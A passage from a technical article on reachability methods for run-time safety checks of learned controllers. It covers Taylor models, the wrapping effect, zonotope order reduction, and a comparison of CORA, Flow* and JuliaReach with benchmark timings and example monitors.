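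Ordinary interval arithmetic keeps no polynomial. It would store sin θ as [−0.2014, 0.2014], and subtracting this interval from itself gives [−0.4028, 0.4028] instead of zero, because the two copies are treated as independent. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) calls this the dependency problem and gives it as the reason for using Taylor models. With the model above, the same subtraction cancels the 0.2a terms and leaves only ±0.0028.

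### One step through the differential equation

For most plants nobody has a formula for the motion, so the program has to build the polynomial from the differential equation x' = f(x). It uses the Picard operator, which turns one guess g at the motion into another:

P(g)(t) = z + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(s)) ds

Here z is the starting state. If P returns the function it started from, that function solves the equation.

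Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, work through the small example x' = x², with z between 1 and 1.25 and a step of 1/8. Applied to the constant guess g = z, the operator returns z + z²t. Applying it again gives z + z²t + z³t² + z⁴t³/3. Each round makes the terms correct to at least one more power of t, and the program stops at the desired order. Qian and Platzer stop after the first round, with p = z + z²t.

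The program still needs a remainder, so it starts with a guess, here [−1/8, 1/8]. It then applies the Picard operator to every function that stays within 1/8 of p. Such a function can be written as p + e, and its square is p² + 2pe + e². Since p is at most 1.5 over this step, 2pe lies between −0.375 and 0.375, and e² lies between 0 and 1/64. Integrating over at most an eighth of a time unit divides these errors by at least eight. The program then adds the terms z³t² and z⁴t³/3, which p lacks, and the result minus p lies between −0.047 and 0.083.

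The resulting interval lies inside the guess, so the program accepts the guess. Schauder's fixed-point theorem justifies this step. The operator maps the whole family of functions into itself, so the family must contain a function that the operator leaves unchanged, and that function is the true motion. The smaller interval is also valid, and the program can repeat the calculation to tighten it further. The largest actual deviation in this example is 0.036.

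The finished model contains t as a variable, so it covers every instant of the step, and the program doesn't need the convex hull and error box of the zonotope algorithm. If the equation includes an additive disturbance from an interval W, the program adds W before integrating, and the remainder must include up to t times W. A disturbance that never changes, such as the slope of a road, could have its own variable in the polynomial, but one that varies freely goes into the remainder.

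### When no remainder fits

If the program instead uses a step of 1/4 with the same polynomial and the same guess, the result can exceed p by about 0.24, which is more than 1/8, so the guess fails. The usual response is to enlarge the guess, but the errors now grow almost as fast as the guess, and with this way of bounding them, no interval passes.

Two steps of 1/8 do work. Even if the program replaces the result of the first step with a plain interval, the second step passes and gives an upper bound of 1.94 at time 1/4, compared with a true maximum of 1.82. A higher order can also help. With terms in t², t³ and t⁴ added, a remainder of ±0.1 passes in a single step of 1/4, and the upper bound is 1.91. Stopping at t³ is not enough here. In *Flow*, Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan describe a tool that adjusts both the step size and the order while it runs.

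Sometimes neither remedy works. In the example, a plant that starts at 1.25 reaches infinity at time 0.8, so no enclosure exists past that time. More often the plant's state stays finite but the method still fails. In their tests on switching plants, Chen and colleagues found no valid remainder for a five-variable model of a steam-engine governor, even with a step of 0.0001. A biological model with 12 variables needed steps of 10⁻⁸.

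Raising the order can even make the enclosure wider. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show why with the function 1/(1 + 25x²). It is smooth for every real x, but it becomes infinite at the complex numbers ±0.2i, so its Taylor series around zero converges only within 0.2 of zero. Over the range from −1 to 1, a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 was 30 million times wider than the function's true range, and higher degrees were worse. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which approximates the function over the whole range instead of around one point, gave an enclosure 1.3 times the true width. Sines and polynomials have no such singularities, but some vehicle models contain fractions that do, and for those the program has to keep the set narrow.

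Xie and Alanwar label their verdicts PROVEN and UNKNOWN, and UNKNOWN doesn't indicate whether the plant is in danger. A run-time check therefore has to reject an action when validation fails, just as it would if the flowpipe touched an obstacle. A program that only tests for contact with obstacles could wrongly accept the action, because an empty flowpipe doesn't touch anything. Retrying with a shorter step or a higher order uses some of the available computation time, so the number of retries is limited.

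A program can also accept a remainder that it should have rejected. Qian and Platzer wrote a separate proof checker and ran it on 17 flowpipes from three tools. It confirmed all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach, eight of those nine at the first step. A rejected flowpipe may still contain the true motion, but they also found enclosures that do not. For x' = x² starting at exactly 1, an integration routine that JuliaReach uses returned an upper bound at time 1/8 that was too low by 1.8 millionths. Flow* reported that a plant was safe when it slightly violated the limit.

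Errors of this size would hardly matter for a car whose position is uncertain by 10 cm, but they mean that the guarantee depends on the code as well as the theorem. The proof checker is too slow to run alongside the plant. For an oscillator with two state variables, it needed about 42 ms for each of the flowpipe's 372 steps. An engineer could still use it to audit recorded flowpipes.

### Keeping the starting state and the action as variables

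The starting state z stays symbolic throughout the calculation, so the finished enclosure is still a function of z. In the next step, the program can substitute the whole model into the new polynomial without first enclosing it in a box. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) gives this as the reason Taylor models can track large starting regions over long times, in applications from particle beams to the solar system.

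The action can be a variable too. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) add it to the state variables. Its rate of change is zero because the action stays constant for the whole control period. A program can then compute one flowpipe for a range of actions and substitute a particular action afterwards.

For a car with speed 10 + 0.1b and heading 0.2a, where b, like a, lies between −1 and 1, the sideways distance after one second is about 2a + 0.02ab metres. The term 0.02ab represents the effect of extra speed, which takes the car further to whichever side it is heading. A box cannot represent this dependence. A zonotope has no products of factors, so it would have to cover the term with an independent generator 2 cm long.

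Shen and Chou measured how much such links matter for a quadrotor. Their program, which uses a simplified kind of Taylor model, took about as long as one that propagates intervals but gave much tighter enclosures. The interval program often returned infinitely large sets, in up to 95% of cases. Cutting the starting set into 64 pieces still left its results very loose.

### More terms and a harder collision test

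A polynomial of order k in n variables can have up to (n + k)!/(n! k!) terms. The car model has ten variables: seven state variables, two action variables and time. The polynomial for each state variable can therefore have up to 11 terms at order 1, 66 at order 2, 286 at order 3 and 1,001 at order 4. Multiplying two full polynomials of order 4 would take about a million products of terms, most of which would exceed order 4 and go into the remainder.

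To limit this, Shen and Chou keep all the linear terms but only those quadratic terms in which time multiplies another variable. Storage then grows with the square of the dimension, and the fixed layout suits a graphics processor. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, computing 100 steps of 0.02 s took 0.20 s on an RTX 4090. The enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs, which underestimates the reachable set.

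Testing for a collision is also harder. The furthest point of a zonotope in a given direction can be computed as a simple sum, but Chen and colleagues note that finding the furthest point of a polynomial is in general an intractable optimisation problem. The program therefore encloses the Taylor model in a simpler set, for instance by moving all terms above order 1 into the remainder, which leaves a zonotope. For the arc, −0.2a² lies between −0.2 and 0, so the forward distance becomes an interval from 9.8 m to just over 10 m. The result is again a strip, half as deep as the one linearisation gave. The program uses this strip only for the collision test and continues propagating the curved model.

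Chen and colleagues check for collisions another way, which they call domain contraction. The program substitutes the polynomials into the inequalities that describe the obstacle, then discards starting states and times that cannot satisfy them. If none remain, there is no collision. Otherwise, a collision is possible only for the starting states and times that are left.

### Choosing between Taylor models and linearised zonotopes

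Taylor models improve more on linearisation when the set is wide. With a heading uncertainty of 0.2 radians, linearisation adds 20 cm to the front of the arc after a second. With 0.02 radians, about one degree, it adds 2 mm, and a curved enclosure would hardly improve the check. The set is usually that narrow during the single control period in which the learned controller's action applies. The braking that follows lasts much longer, and if the car steers while braking, the Taylor model's extra terms can prevent a false alarm.

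Curved sets have also been more accurate in experiments. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) introduces a representation that generalises both zonotopes and Taylor models, and its enclosures were much tighter than those of plain zonotopes on the paper's nonlinear examples. They were also faster to compute overall, because the set no longer had to be split to keep the linearisation error down. Comparing the tools themselves is harder. Geretti (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Nonlinear Dynamics*, reports on six tools applied to seven shared problems but deliberately doesn't rank them. The tools include CORA, which uses zonotopes, and Ariadne, which uses Taylor models.

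At run time, the order of the Taylor models has to stay low. *Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) checked a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with three state variables, every 0.2 s on a laptop. With ten verification steps per check, only Taylor models of order 3 or lower finished within 0.2 s on average, which does not guarantee that they would in the worst case. The program also propagated the network's future decisions. Checking a single action does not require this, so the same laptop could probably handle somewhat more computation per check.

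A longer horizon takes more computing time and can also enlarge the enclosures. When Yang and colleagues went from 10 to 30 verification steps, the share of time the robot spent under the obstacle-avoidance controller rose from 27% to 32%, partly because the robot reacted to obstacles earlier and partly because the enclosures grew. Shen and Chou saw stronger growth for a quadrotor under a neural controller. With a horizon five times as long as in their main tests, 42% of the flowpipes became infinitely large. Splitting the starting set along the three attitude angles reduced this to 24%.

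## The wrapping effect and how it is contained

An enclosure can keep growing even when the reachable set stays the same size. Suppose a program encloses the reachable set in a box, moves the box forward one step and encloses the result in a new box. The new box usually contains some states that the plant cannot reach. The program cannot distinguish them from the reachable ones, so it moves them forward too, and the next box has to cover them as well. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, credit Ramon Moore with first observing this wrapping effect in 1965. In bad cases the enclosure becomes so large that the program has to give up.

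### A rotating square

Moore's standard example is the plant x' = y, y' = −x. It describes a weight bouncing on a spring without friction, where x is the weight's displacement and y is its velocity in suitable units. Every state circles the origin at the same rate, so a set of states turns without changing its size or shape.

*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) starts with a square of width 0.1 centred on the point (1, 0). After a 45-degree turn, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. The program turns this box by another 45 degrees and encloses it in a new one. After eight steps, the weight has completed one cycle and the true set is back where it started, still 0.1 wide, but the box is 0.1 × (√2)⁸ = 1.6 wide.

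When a step turns the set by an angle θ, the width grows by a factor of |cos θ| + |sin θ|. The table shows the total growth over a full turn.

| Steps per turn | Angle per step | Growth per step | Growth per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.414 | 16 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.307 | 72 |
| 36 | 10° | 1.158 | 199 |
| 360 | 1° | 1.017 | 480 |

When a square is rotated by a small angle θ, in radians, the upright box around it grows by a factor close to 1 + θ. Over a full turn of 2π, the compounded growth approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps get smaller. Rotating in steps of 90 degrees causes no growth, because the turned square fits an upright box of the same size.

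Errors other than wrapping shrink as the step gets shorter. The centre of the square moves along a circle of radius 1, and a straight line between two successive positions misses the arc by up to 0.076 with steps of 45 degrees, but by only 0.00004 with steps of 1 degree. Shortening the step to tighten a loose flowpipe therefore reduces the error within each step but wraps the set more often, and with boxes the flowpipe can end up looser than before.

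### Dropping generators from a zonotope

A zonotope avoids the problem in this example because its two generators turn with the square. Over many steps, however, the disturbance adds so many generators that the program must reduce the zonotope's order, which is the number of generators divided by the number of state variables.

The usual way to reduce the order, according to *Ellipsotopes* (2021), a paper on a generalisation of zonotopes, is to enclose some of the generators in a box. Girard's version works as follows for a plant that turns every state by about 37 degrees per step, so that (x, y) moves to (0.8x + 0.6y, −0.6x + 0.8y). The starting set is a square with generators (5, 0) and (0, 5), in centimetres, and the disturbance adds (1, 0) and (0, 1) in every step. After two steps there are six generators:

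(1.4, −4.8), (4.8, 1.4), (0.8, −0.6), (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0), (0, 1)

Suppose that the program allows only four.

1. It scores each generator by the sum of its absolute entries minus the largest one. In two dimensions this is simply the smaller entry, so the scores are 1.4, 1.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0. A generator that points along an axis scores zero because a box can represent it exactly.

2. It keeps the generators with the highest scores, here (1.4, −4.8) and (4.8, 1.4). It can keep only two because the box will need the other two places.

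3. It adds up the absolute entries of the remaining four generators, which gives 0.8 + 0.6 + 1 + 0 = 2.4 horizontally and 0.6 + 0.8 + 0 + 1 = 2.4 vertically.

4. It replaces those four with the box generators (2.4, 0) and (0, 2.4).

The zonotope reaches 8.6 cm to the right of its centre both before and after order reduction, so a test against a vertical wall gives the same result. When the set turns again in the next step and the new disturbance is added, the unreduced zonotope reaches 10.08 cm and the reduced one 10.80 cm. If the program had put all six generators into a single box, the set would reach 13.04 cm. Order reduction brings wrapping back, but only for the part of the set that goes into the box.

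Scott's method, another common choice, stretches the generators it keeps until they cover the ones it drops. In the example, (0.8, −0.6) is 0.16 times the first generator plus 0.12 times the second, and (0.6, 0.8) is −0.12 times the first plus 0.16 times the second. Lengthening both long generators by 28% covers these two short ones, and the program can leave (1, 0) and (0, 1) as they are. The zonotope now reaches 8.94 cm, farther than with the box. But the stretched generators turn with the set, so one step later the zonotope reaches 10.64 cm, less far than with the box. The method fails when the generators it stretches are nearly parallel, because covering a generator that points in another direction then takes very large multiples of them.

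### Choosing a reduction method at run time

A program that runs indefinitely with noisy sensors cannot avoid reduction. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that calculates an industrial robot's position from measured accelerations and checks that the robot stays within its area. The sensor's calibration error is constant, so one generator represents it for the whole run, but the random error is new in every measurement, so each measurement adds another generator.

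Finkbeiner and colleagues compared six reduction methods on this robot and judged Scott's the best compromise between speed and precision. The false alarm rate was 2.5% with Girard's method, 2.7% with Scott's, and 6.6% with boxing everything. In a separate timing test, all methods took less than 100 microseconds per measurement.

On a robot arm, the same methods did much worse. In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm with five joints and monitored it ten times a second for entry into a forbidden region. At one typical limit on zonotope size, the false-alarm rate was 29.7% for the best fixed method and 39.7% for Scott's method. A program that chose among four methods at each step had rates between 1.8% and 5.1%, depending on how it chose. These rates compare each monitor with one that never reduces its zonotope, so they measure only the false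 alarms that reduction causes.

Switching between methods produced most of this gain, and looking ahead added little. A program that tried all four methods and picked the best for the current step had a rate of 2.0%, and one that also predicted the next four measurements had a rate of 1.8%. Both programs chose a method by trial, which takes time. A group of three small neural networks, trained to imitate such a program, reached 1.9% and ran much faster on a Raspberry Pi 5. A bad choice by the networks cannot make the monitor miss a violation, because all four methods return a set that contains the original one.

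The predictive programs chose Scott's method about 85% of the time, although it performed poorly when used alone. Krsmanović and colleagues suspect that an occasional boxing step separates generators that have become nearly parallel, so that Scott's method works well again.

*RAZeR* (2026), by Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, makes this choice for each generator separately and without trial runs. It uses the matrix M that will move the set forward in the next step. If the program puts a generator g into a box now, the next step increases the total size of the enclosing box by

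W(M, g) = ‖ |M| |g| ‖₁ − ‖ M g ‖₁

Here |M| and |g| are M and g with each entry replaced by its absolute value, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For (0.8, −0.6) in the example, this gives 1.96 − 1.24 = 0.72. The generator (0.6, 0.8) also adds 0.72, and the two generators along the axes add nothing. The total, 1.44, equals the excess found above, 0.72 cm horizontally and 0.72 cm vertically. A similar formula gives the excess from stretching. RAZeR stretches where that adds less, and boxes the remaining surplus. Here, it would stretch the long generators to cover the two tilted ones and leave the other two unchanged, as in the calculation that reached 10.64 cm.

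On eleven nonlinear test problems, RAZeR gave tighter final sets than the best fixed method in almost all cases and took about 10% longer on average. It did worse on the ROBE and JET benchmarks, which its developers attribute to poor predictions of the next matrix. RAZeR was about five times as fast as the quickest predictive selector in the comparison. These analyses ran offline in MATLAB on a laptop, so they don't show that a check would meet a deadline in a control loop. The developers also describe an option that would suit such a check. If the rows of M are the directions perpendicular to an obstacle's faces, the program chooses reductions that add little to the set in the direction of the obstacle.

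### Keeping the disturbance separate

For a linear plant, the program can avoid compounding the error altogether. The algorithm described earlier obtains each enclosure from the previous one as ΦEₖ ⊕ V, where Φ is short for e^(Aδ) and V contains the effect of the disturbance over one step. Written out in full, this is

Eₖ = ΦᵏE₀ ⊕ Φᵏ⁻¹V ⊕ … ⊕ ΦV ⊕ V

The program can compute the same sum in a different order. It maintains the turned starting set ΦᵏE₀, the latest turned disturbance ΦᵏV, and a running total S of all the disturbance terms so far. In every step, it does three things:

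1. It adds the latest disturbance set to S, and stores the result as a box.
2. It multiplies the starting set and the disturbance set by Φ.
3. It adds S to the turned starting set to obtain the enclosure.

The first two sets never gain generators. S does not need more generators either, because it is a box and the program never multiplies it by Φ. Since S is never rotated, the corners that boxing adds cause no further excess. The smallest box around a sum of sets is the sum of their smallest boxes, so S remains the tightest box around the accumulated disturbance.

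In the numerical example, the turned starting square reaches 6.44 cm after three steps, and the disturbance terms add 1 + 1.4 + 1.24 = 3.64 cm. The total of 10.08 cm is exact, and computing it takes only four generators. A diagonal obstacle could still cause a false alarm, because S has corners that the true disturbance set lacks.

This method needs the same matrix in every step. If the fallback is a feedback controller, the matrix changes when the fallback takes over, and the program has to transform S once at that point. A nonlinear plant has a new linearisation in every step, so the program would have to transform every earlier disturbance and error set by each new matrix, and either store all these sets or reduce them.

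### Turning the coordinates with the set

A box can also follow a rotation if its axes turn with it. Rudolf Lohner's method does this by storing a box together with a matrix that describes its orientation. Zhang and Yap tested the method on Moore's example. Their program covers the final set with small upright boxes to a tolerance of 0.02, splitting the starting set as finely as necessary. When it also used upright boxes during the propagation, it needed more and more boxes over the turn. With Lohner's method, it needed 85 boxes at the start and at each of the eight later times they examined.

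Neher and colleagues explain that wrapping hardly affects the polynomial part of a Taylor model. But it does enlarge the remainder, which is a box aligned with the axes and also has to cover any freely varying disturbance. Eight rotations of 45 degrees each would enlarge a remainder of ±0.01 to ±0.16, even if the polynomial followed the set perfectly.

Preconditioning applies Lohner's idea to this remainder. The program writes the Taylor model as

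c + Q (p + I)

where c is the centre, p is the polynomial, I is the remainder and the columns of Q are perpendicular axes that turn with the set. For a pure rotation, Q takes up the whole movement and I does not grow. The program has to compute new axes in each step and rewrite the polynomial in the new coordinates. For a handful of state variables the matrix work is small, but rewriting a polynomial with hundreds of terms is not. If the motion also shears the set, perpendicular axes do not fit it exactly and some wrapping remains.

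A related technique, shrink wrapping, slightly enlarges the polynomial's coefficients until the polynomial alone covers the remainder, then sets the remainder to zero. Later work corrected a flaw in the original theorem behind it, so an engineer should check which version a program uses.

### Splitting the set

The program can also cut the starting set into smaller pieces and propagate each one separately. In Moore's example, cutting the square into four pieces of width 0.05 doesn't change the growth factor of 16, so each piece ends up in a box 0.8 wide. The centres of the pieces return to where they started, so the boxes together are 0.85 wide instead of 1.6.

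Reducing the final width to 0.2 takes 15 pieces along each side, or 225 in total. With seven state variables, cutting every side into 15 would give 171 million pieces. Zhang and Yap prove a bound for their own algorithm that also has the number of state variables as an exponent. Better enclosures for the pieces may not help much. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, disputes a claim that Taylor models cure this exponential growth. Early results from global optimisation, where programs split boxes repeatedly, suggested to him that Taylor models delay the growth very little.

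Splitting can reduce an error that better coordinates cannot. In another example that Zhang and Yap analyse, the plant x' = 0, y' = x² starts on the line segment from x = −1 to x = 1 at y = 0. After one time unit, its states form the parabola y = x². As with the arc of cars earlier, any single convex enclosure also covers the empty space inside the curve, even if the program computes the motion exactly. Several small sets can follow the curve, but the number of sets rises quickly as the tolerance tightens. Their program used 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3, 2,389 for 0.1 and 46,421 for 0.02.

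### Restarting from a measurement

An offline analysis has to follow one set from the beginning of a run to the end. If a plant oscillates once every two seconds and the analysis covers 20 seconds, the plant makes ten full turns, and boxes computed with very short steps could grow by a factor of about 2 × 10²⁷. A run-time check discards its flowpipe after each control period and starts again from a new measurement, so it does not inherit the excess from earlier checks. Over a horizon of half a second, the same plant makes a quarter turn, and the boxes grow by a factor of at most 4.8.

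The short horizon may also make order reduction unnecessary. In the example of the car in front of the wall, accelerating for one period and then braking takes about 2.25 seconds, or 23 steps of 0.1 s. If the car model has seven state variables and each step adds seven generators, the final zonotope has 7 + 23 × 7 = 168 generators. A computer can easily store and multiply this many, so the program can keep them all. If the plant is nonlinear, the linearisation errors add more generators, but the total is still only a few hundred.

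Taylor models also work better when the starting set is small. Neumaier considers them suitable for inputs known about as accurately as engineering measurements, with errors of up to a few per cent. The effect of a longer horizon varies between plants. In Zhang and Yap's tests, one nonlinear problem needed at most 10 starting boxes for horizons up to 2 time units and 56 for a horizon of 4, while the number for another rose only from 8 to 11.

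Restarting helps much less if the sensors cannot provide a small set of possible states. The industrial robot above measures its acceleration, and its monitor calculates the position by adding up all movements since the start. The monitor never receives a position measurement, so the excess from each reduction stays in the estimate. A run-time check that started from this estimate would begin every control period with hours of accumulated excess. An occasional position measurement from a camera or satellite receiver would limit this excess, because the program could discard all positions inconsistent with the measurement.

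Unstable plants amplify small errors even over short horizons. Without a controller, an inverted pendulum with its weight one metre above the pivot can deviate from upright by about 23 times the initial error after one second and more than 500 times after two. No choice of set shape can remove this growth or the growth caused by uncertain model parameters, because both are real. The instability also multiplies any excess introduced in the first steps. Over a single control period of 0.1 s, the factor is only about 1.4. After that, a good fallback controller pulls neighbouring paths back together, but the enclosure captures this only if the program propagates the plant and the fallback as one system. If the program instead encloses the fallback's commands in a separate box, it loses the link between each deviation and the command that corrects it, and the enclosure can grow as if there were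 no controller.

The length of the fallback manoeuvre can matter more than the length of the control period. If the braking car also sways once per second, it completes more than two cycles before it stops, and upright boxes with short steps could grow by a factor of over a million. Zonotopes avoid this growth as long as the program keeps all their generators, but long manoeuvres can produce too many to keep. If an aircraft with seven state variables needs 30 seconds to reach a safe circling pattern, the zonotope would gain more than 2,000 generators with steps of 0.1 s. The program would then have to reduce the number of generators repeatedly within a single check, unless a larger terminal safe set shortened the flowpipe.

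## What CORA, Flow* and JuliaReach offer for a run-time check

Engineers rarely program zonotopes or Taylor models from scratch, because existing packages contain the set operations and propagation algorithms. Three of the best known are CORA, Flow* and JuliaReach. Their developers wrote them mainly for analysis before deployment, where a computation may take minutes.

| | CORA | Flow* | JuliaReach |
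|---|---|---|---|
| Language | MATLAB | C++ | Julia |
| Main sets for nonlinear plants | zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes | Taylor models | Taylor models |
| Plants | linear, nonlinear, switching, with algebraic constraints | nonlinear, switching | linear, nonlinear, switching |
| Step size | by hand or automatic | can adapt during the run | automatic, from a tolerance |
| Order of the sets | by hand or automatic | can adapt during the run | by hand |

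CORA covers the widest range of the three tools. The manual for its 2026 version, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, lists eleven basic kinds of set, including polynomial zonotopes, which can curve because their factors may be multiplied. The manual describes CORA as a toolbox for the "prototypical design" of reachability algorithms, and a user can swap algorithms without rewriting the rest of the program.

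CORA's function `contains` can perform the last test of each check, whether the final enclosure lies inside the terminal safe set. In earlier versions, "false" could mean either that part of the enclosure lay outside the safe set or that CORA had failed to prove containment. The 2026 version also returns a certificate that distinguishes the two cases. A run-time check must reject the action in both cases, but engineers can now tell from a log how many rejections occurred because CORA couldn't decide whether the enclosure was contained.

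JuliaReach is a collection of Julia packages. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on nonlinear plants (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes how JuliaReach handles such plants. The program first computes an ordinary Taylor series in time, without proving an error bound, and derives the step size from the last two coefficients. It then repeats the calculation with intervals to obtain a remainder, which it validates with the Picard operator.

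The user chooses two polynomial orders, one for time and one for the starting state. JuliaReach's developers set the order for the starting state to 1 on all six nonlinear problems that it solved in 2026. The polynomial part of the enclosure was therefore a zonotope at any one instant, and the remainder covered any curvature. JuliaReach achieved its short computation times on these problems without using curved sets.

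JuliaReach does not support disturbances that vary over time for nonlinear plants. In a car benchmark, its developers replaced each disturbance with an unknown constant, so the resulting proof covers only disturbances that stay constant. An engineer who needs protection against gusts or rough roads would have to extend the method first.

Flow* is a compiled library, so a control program can call it directly. CORA needs MATLAB to be running. Julia compiles a function when the program first calls it, so a monitor that used JuliaReach should run a few dummy checks before the plant starts moving. Geretti and colleagues report that recent changes to the Julia compiler slowed JuliaReach significantly and prompted its developers to revise their code. A team would therefore have to keep every component at a fixed version and repeat its timing tests after any update.

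### Times on shared benchmarks

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition in which developers apply their tools to the same problems on the same hardware. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) report the results for linear plants in a separate *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. CORA and JuliaReach entered both the linear and nonlinear categories. Xin Chen, a developer of Flow*, co-wrote the *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* on nonlinear plants (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2020), but Flow* was not among the five tools in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) or the six tools in 2026, so the competition provides no recent computation times for Flow*.

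| Problem | State variables | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a planned path, nonlinear | 10 | 152 s | 32 s, constant disturbances |
| Two coupled oscillators, nonlinear | 5 | 571 s | 0.4 s |
| Enzyme model, narrow starting set, nonlinear | 7 | 9.3 s | 1.1 s |
| Enzyme model, wide starting set, nonlinear | 7 | 248 s | 0.9 s |
| Spacecraft approaching a station, nonlinear | 4 | 37 s | 61 s |
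| Vehicle powertrain, linear with switching | 51 | 227 s | 0.009 s |
| Random plant, linear | 10 | 5.7 s | 0.18 s |
| Random plant, linear | 50 | 0.42 s | 14.7 s |
| Random plant, linear | 100 | 37 s | crashed |
| Random plant, linear | 500 | 7.8 s | no result |

JuliaReach was faster on most of the named problems, sometimes by a factor of more than a thousand. But the developers of CORA and JuliaReach knew these problems in advance and tuned their settings for them. For the coupled oscillators, CORA's developers split the starting set into 13 pieces and shrank the flowpipe by placing two artificial surfaces in its path, because otherwise the enclosure would have exploded in size. For the chemical reaction problem, JuliaReach's developers changed the tolerance partway through the run.

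Nobody could tune their tools for the random plants, because the organisers generated them on the evaluation server. They also placed the unsafe sets close to the reachable set, so that only a tight enclosure would pass. CORA solved all six problems, including one with 5,000 state variables, and JuliaReach solved the two smallest. Althoff and colleagues think this category best indicates how a tool performs in practice, since most users have neither the time nor the knowledge to tune a tool.

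A run-time check is more like the random plants than the named problems, because the situation is new in every control period and no expert is present to adjust the settings. A setting that works on one plant can fail on another. When Krsmanović and colleagues tested RAZeR in CORA, some runs with established order-reduction methods failed because the set exploded in size.

Which tool is faster also depends on the kind of disturbance. One linear benchmark is a beam with 2,000 state variables and an uncertain load at one end. When the load was constant, JuliaReach took 3.7 s and CORA took 37 s. When it could vary freely within the same bounds, JuliaReach took 869 s and CORA took 68 s. JuliaReach needed a step 900 times shorter for the varying load. Wind and road bumps vary freely, so the second pair of times is more relevant to an engineer choosing a tool for a linear plant.

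### From a benchmark time to a single check

Most benchmark runs are much longer than one check, but the time per step allows a rough estimate. For the chemical reaction mentioned above, Geretti and colleagues also list the number of steps. Over three versions of the problem, CORA took 9 to 12 ms per step and JuliaReach 0.5 to 0.8 ms. The car in front of the wall needed 23 steps of 0.1 s to come to rest. At these rates, one check would take CORA 0.2 to 0.3 s and JuliaReach 12 to 17 ms.

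With a control period of 0.1 s, only JuliaReach would finish in time, but this estimate could be wrong in either direction. CORA was tuning its own parameters during these runs and would probably be faster with fixed settings. Either tool would take longer on a car, because the reaction has only three state variables, starts from an exactly known state and has no disturbance.

The published times also leave out part of the work. On the car benchmark, the organisers timed the computation of the reachable set but not the processing before and after it, and a separate Python script tested for collisions. A run-time check has to finish all of these steps before the new action is due.

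The competition gives one time per problem, but meeting a deadline depends on the slowest check. Tools that refine their own settings are slowest when the flowpipe passes close to the unsafe set, because a coarse enclosure is not enough there. For the random plants, JuliaReach's script began with a step of 0.01 and halved it whenever the result was inconclusive, until the step fell below 0.00001. That allows ten attempts, and a run that needs all ten computes 1,023 times as many steps as one that succeeds on the first. If a vehicle used this script unchanged, most checks might finish quickly, but those near an obstacle might not finish.

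The number of state variables is also a poor guide to how long a check takes. CORA took 14 times as long for the random plant with 10 variables as for the one with 50. An engineer can only find out the time by running the check on the plant's own model and computer, in situations where the check narrowly passes or fails.

### Two monitors that use Flow*

*ReachFlow* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor for a self-driving racing car whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning. The car is meant to follow waypoints. The monitor computes an enclosure of the car's motion in the near future, and if this predicts a large deviation from the planned path, a fallback controller steers the car back. The paper demonstrates a stretch of driving that the monitor verified as safe and another in which the fallback had to intervene. The verification uses a prototype program that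 calls the Flow* library.

The unsafe set in this design consists of deviations from the path, not obstacles. Staying close to the path therefore prevents a collision only if the path is clear, with enough room on both sides for the permitted deviation. Another program has to ensure this.

Two of the same researchers later worked on a monitor that also covers collisions with obstacles and the edge of the track. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of it in a detailed racing simulator. Its fallback is a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the beginning of the plan. The monitor lets the car give up long-term safety temporarily, as long as it remains safe in the short term and can recover. This requirement is weaker than that of the cycle described at the beginning,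 which needs a verified way of stopping in every control period.

Yang and colleagues use Flow* through another tool, POLAR-Express, on a simulated Turtlebot. The robot's neural network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. It receives the robot's estimated position and heading and returns a speed and a turning rate. Yang and colleagues trained the network to imitate 100 recorded runs in a room without obstacles, then put obstacles of random size and position in the robot's way.

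POLAR-Express propagates a Taylor model through the network one layer at a time. The activation functions have no Taylor series at their kinks, so POLAR-Express approximates them with Bernstein polynomials and bounds the error. This gives a set of possible actions, which Flow* uses to compute where the robot could be after the next step. POLAR-Express then continues from there. To reduce wrapping, it stores the remainders together with the matrices that transform them and evaluates the result only at the end.

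If the flowpipe touches an obstacle, an avoidance controller takes over and steers the robot anticlockwise around it at a constant distance. The program keeps checking the network and returns control to it once the flowpipe is clear. Increasing the number of verification steps from 10 to 30 gave the avoidance controller a larger share of the time and lengthened the run from about 78 s to about 89 s.

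The robot steered past single and multiple obstacles in these simulations, but the method doesn't guarantee that it always will. Each flowpipe starts from a single estimated position and includes no disturbance, and Yang and colleagues leave uncertainty to future work. They also assume that the avoidance controller is safe instead of verifying it, and they acknowledge that it could take the robot into states the network cannot recover from.

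A late result would be much less serious for the robot than for a car because the robot is slow. At its limit of 0.22 m/s, it moves 4.4 cm in the 0.2 s between two checks, while a car at 10 m/s would travel 2 m.

### Running the tool before deployment

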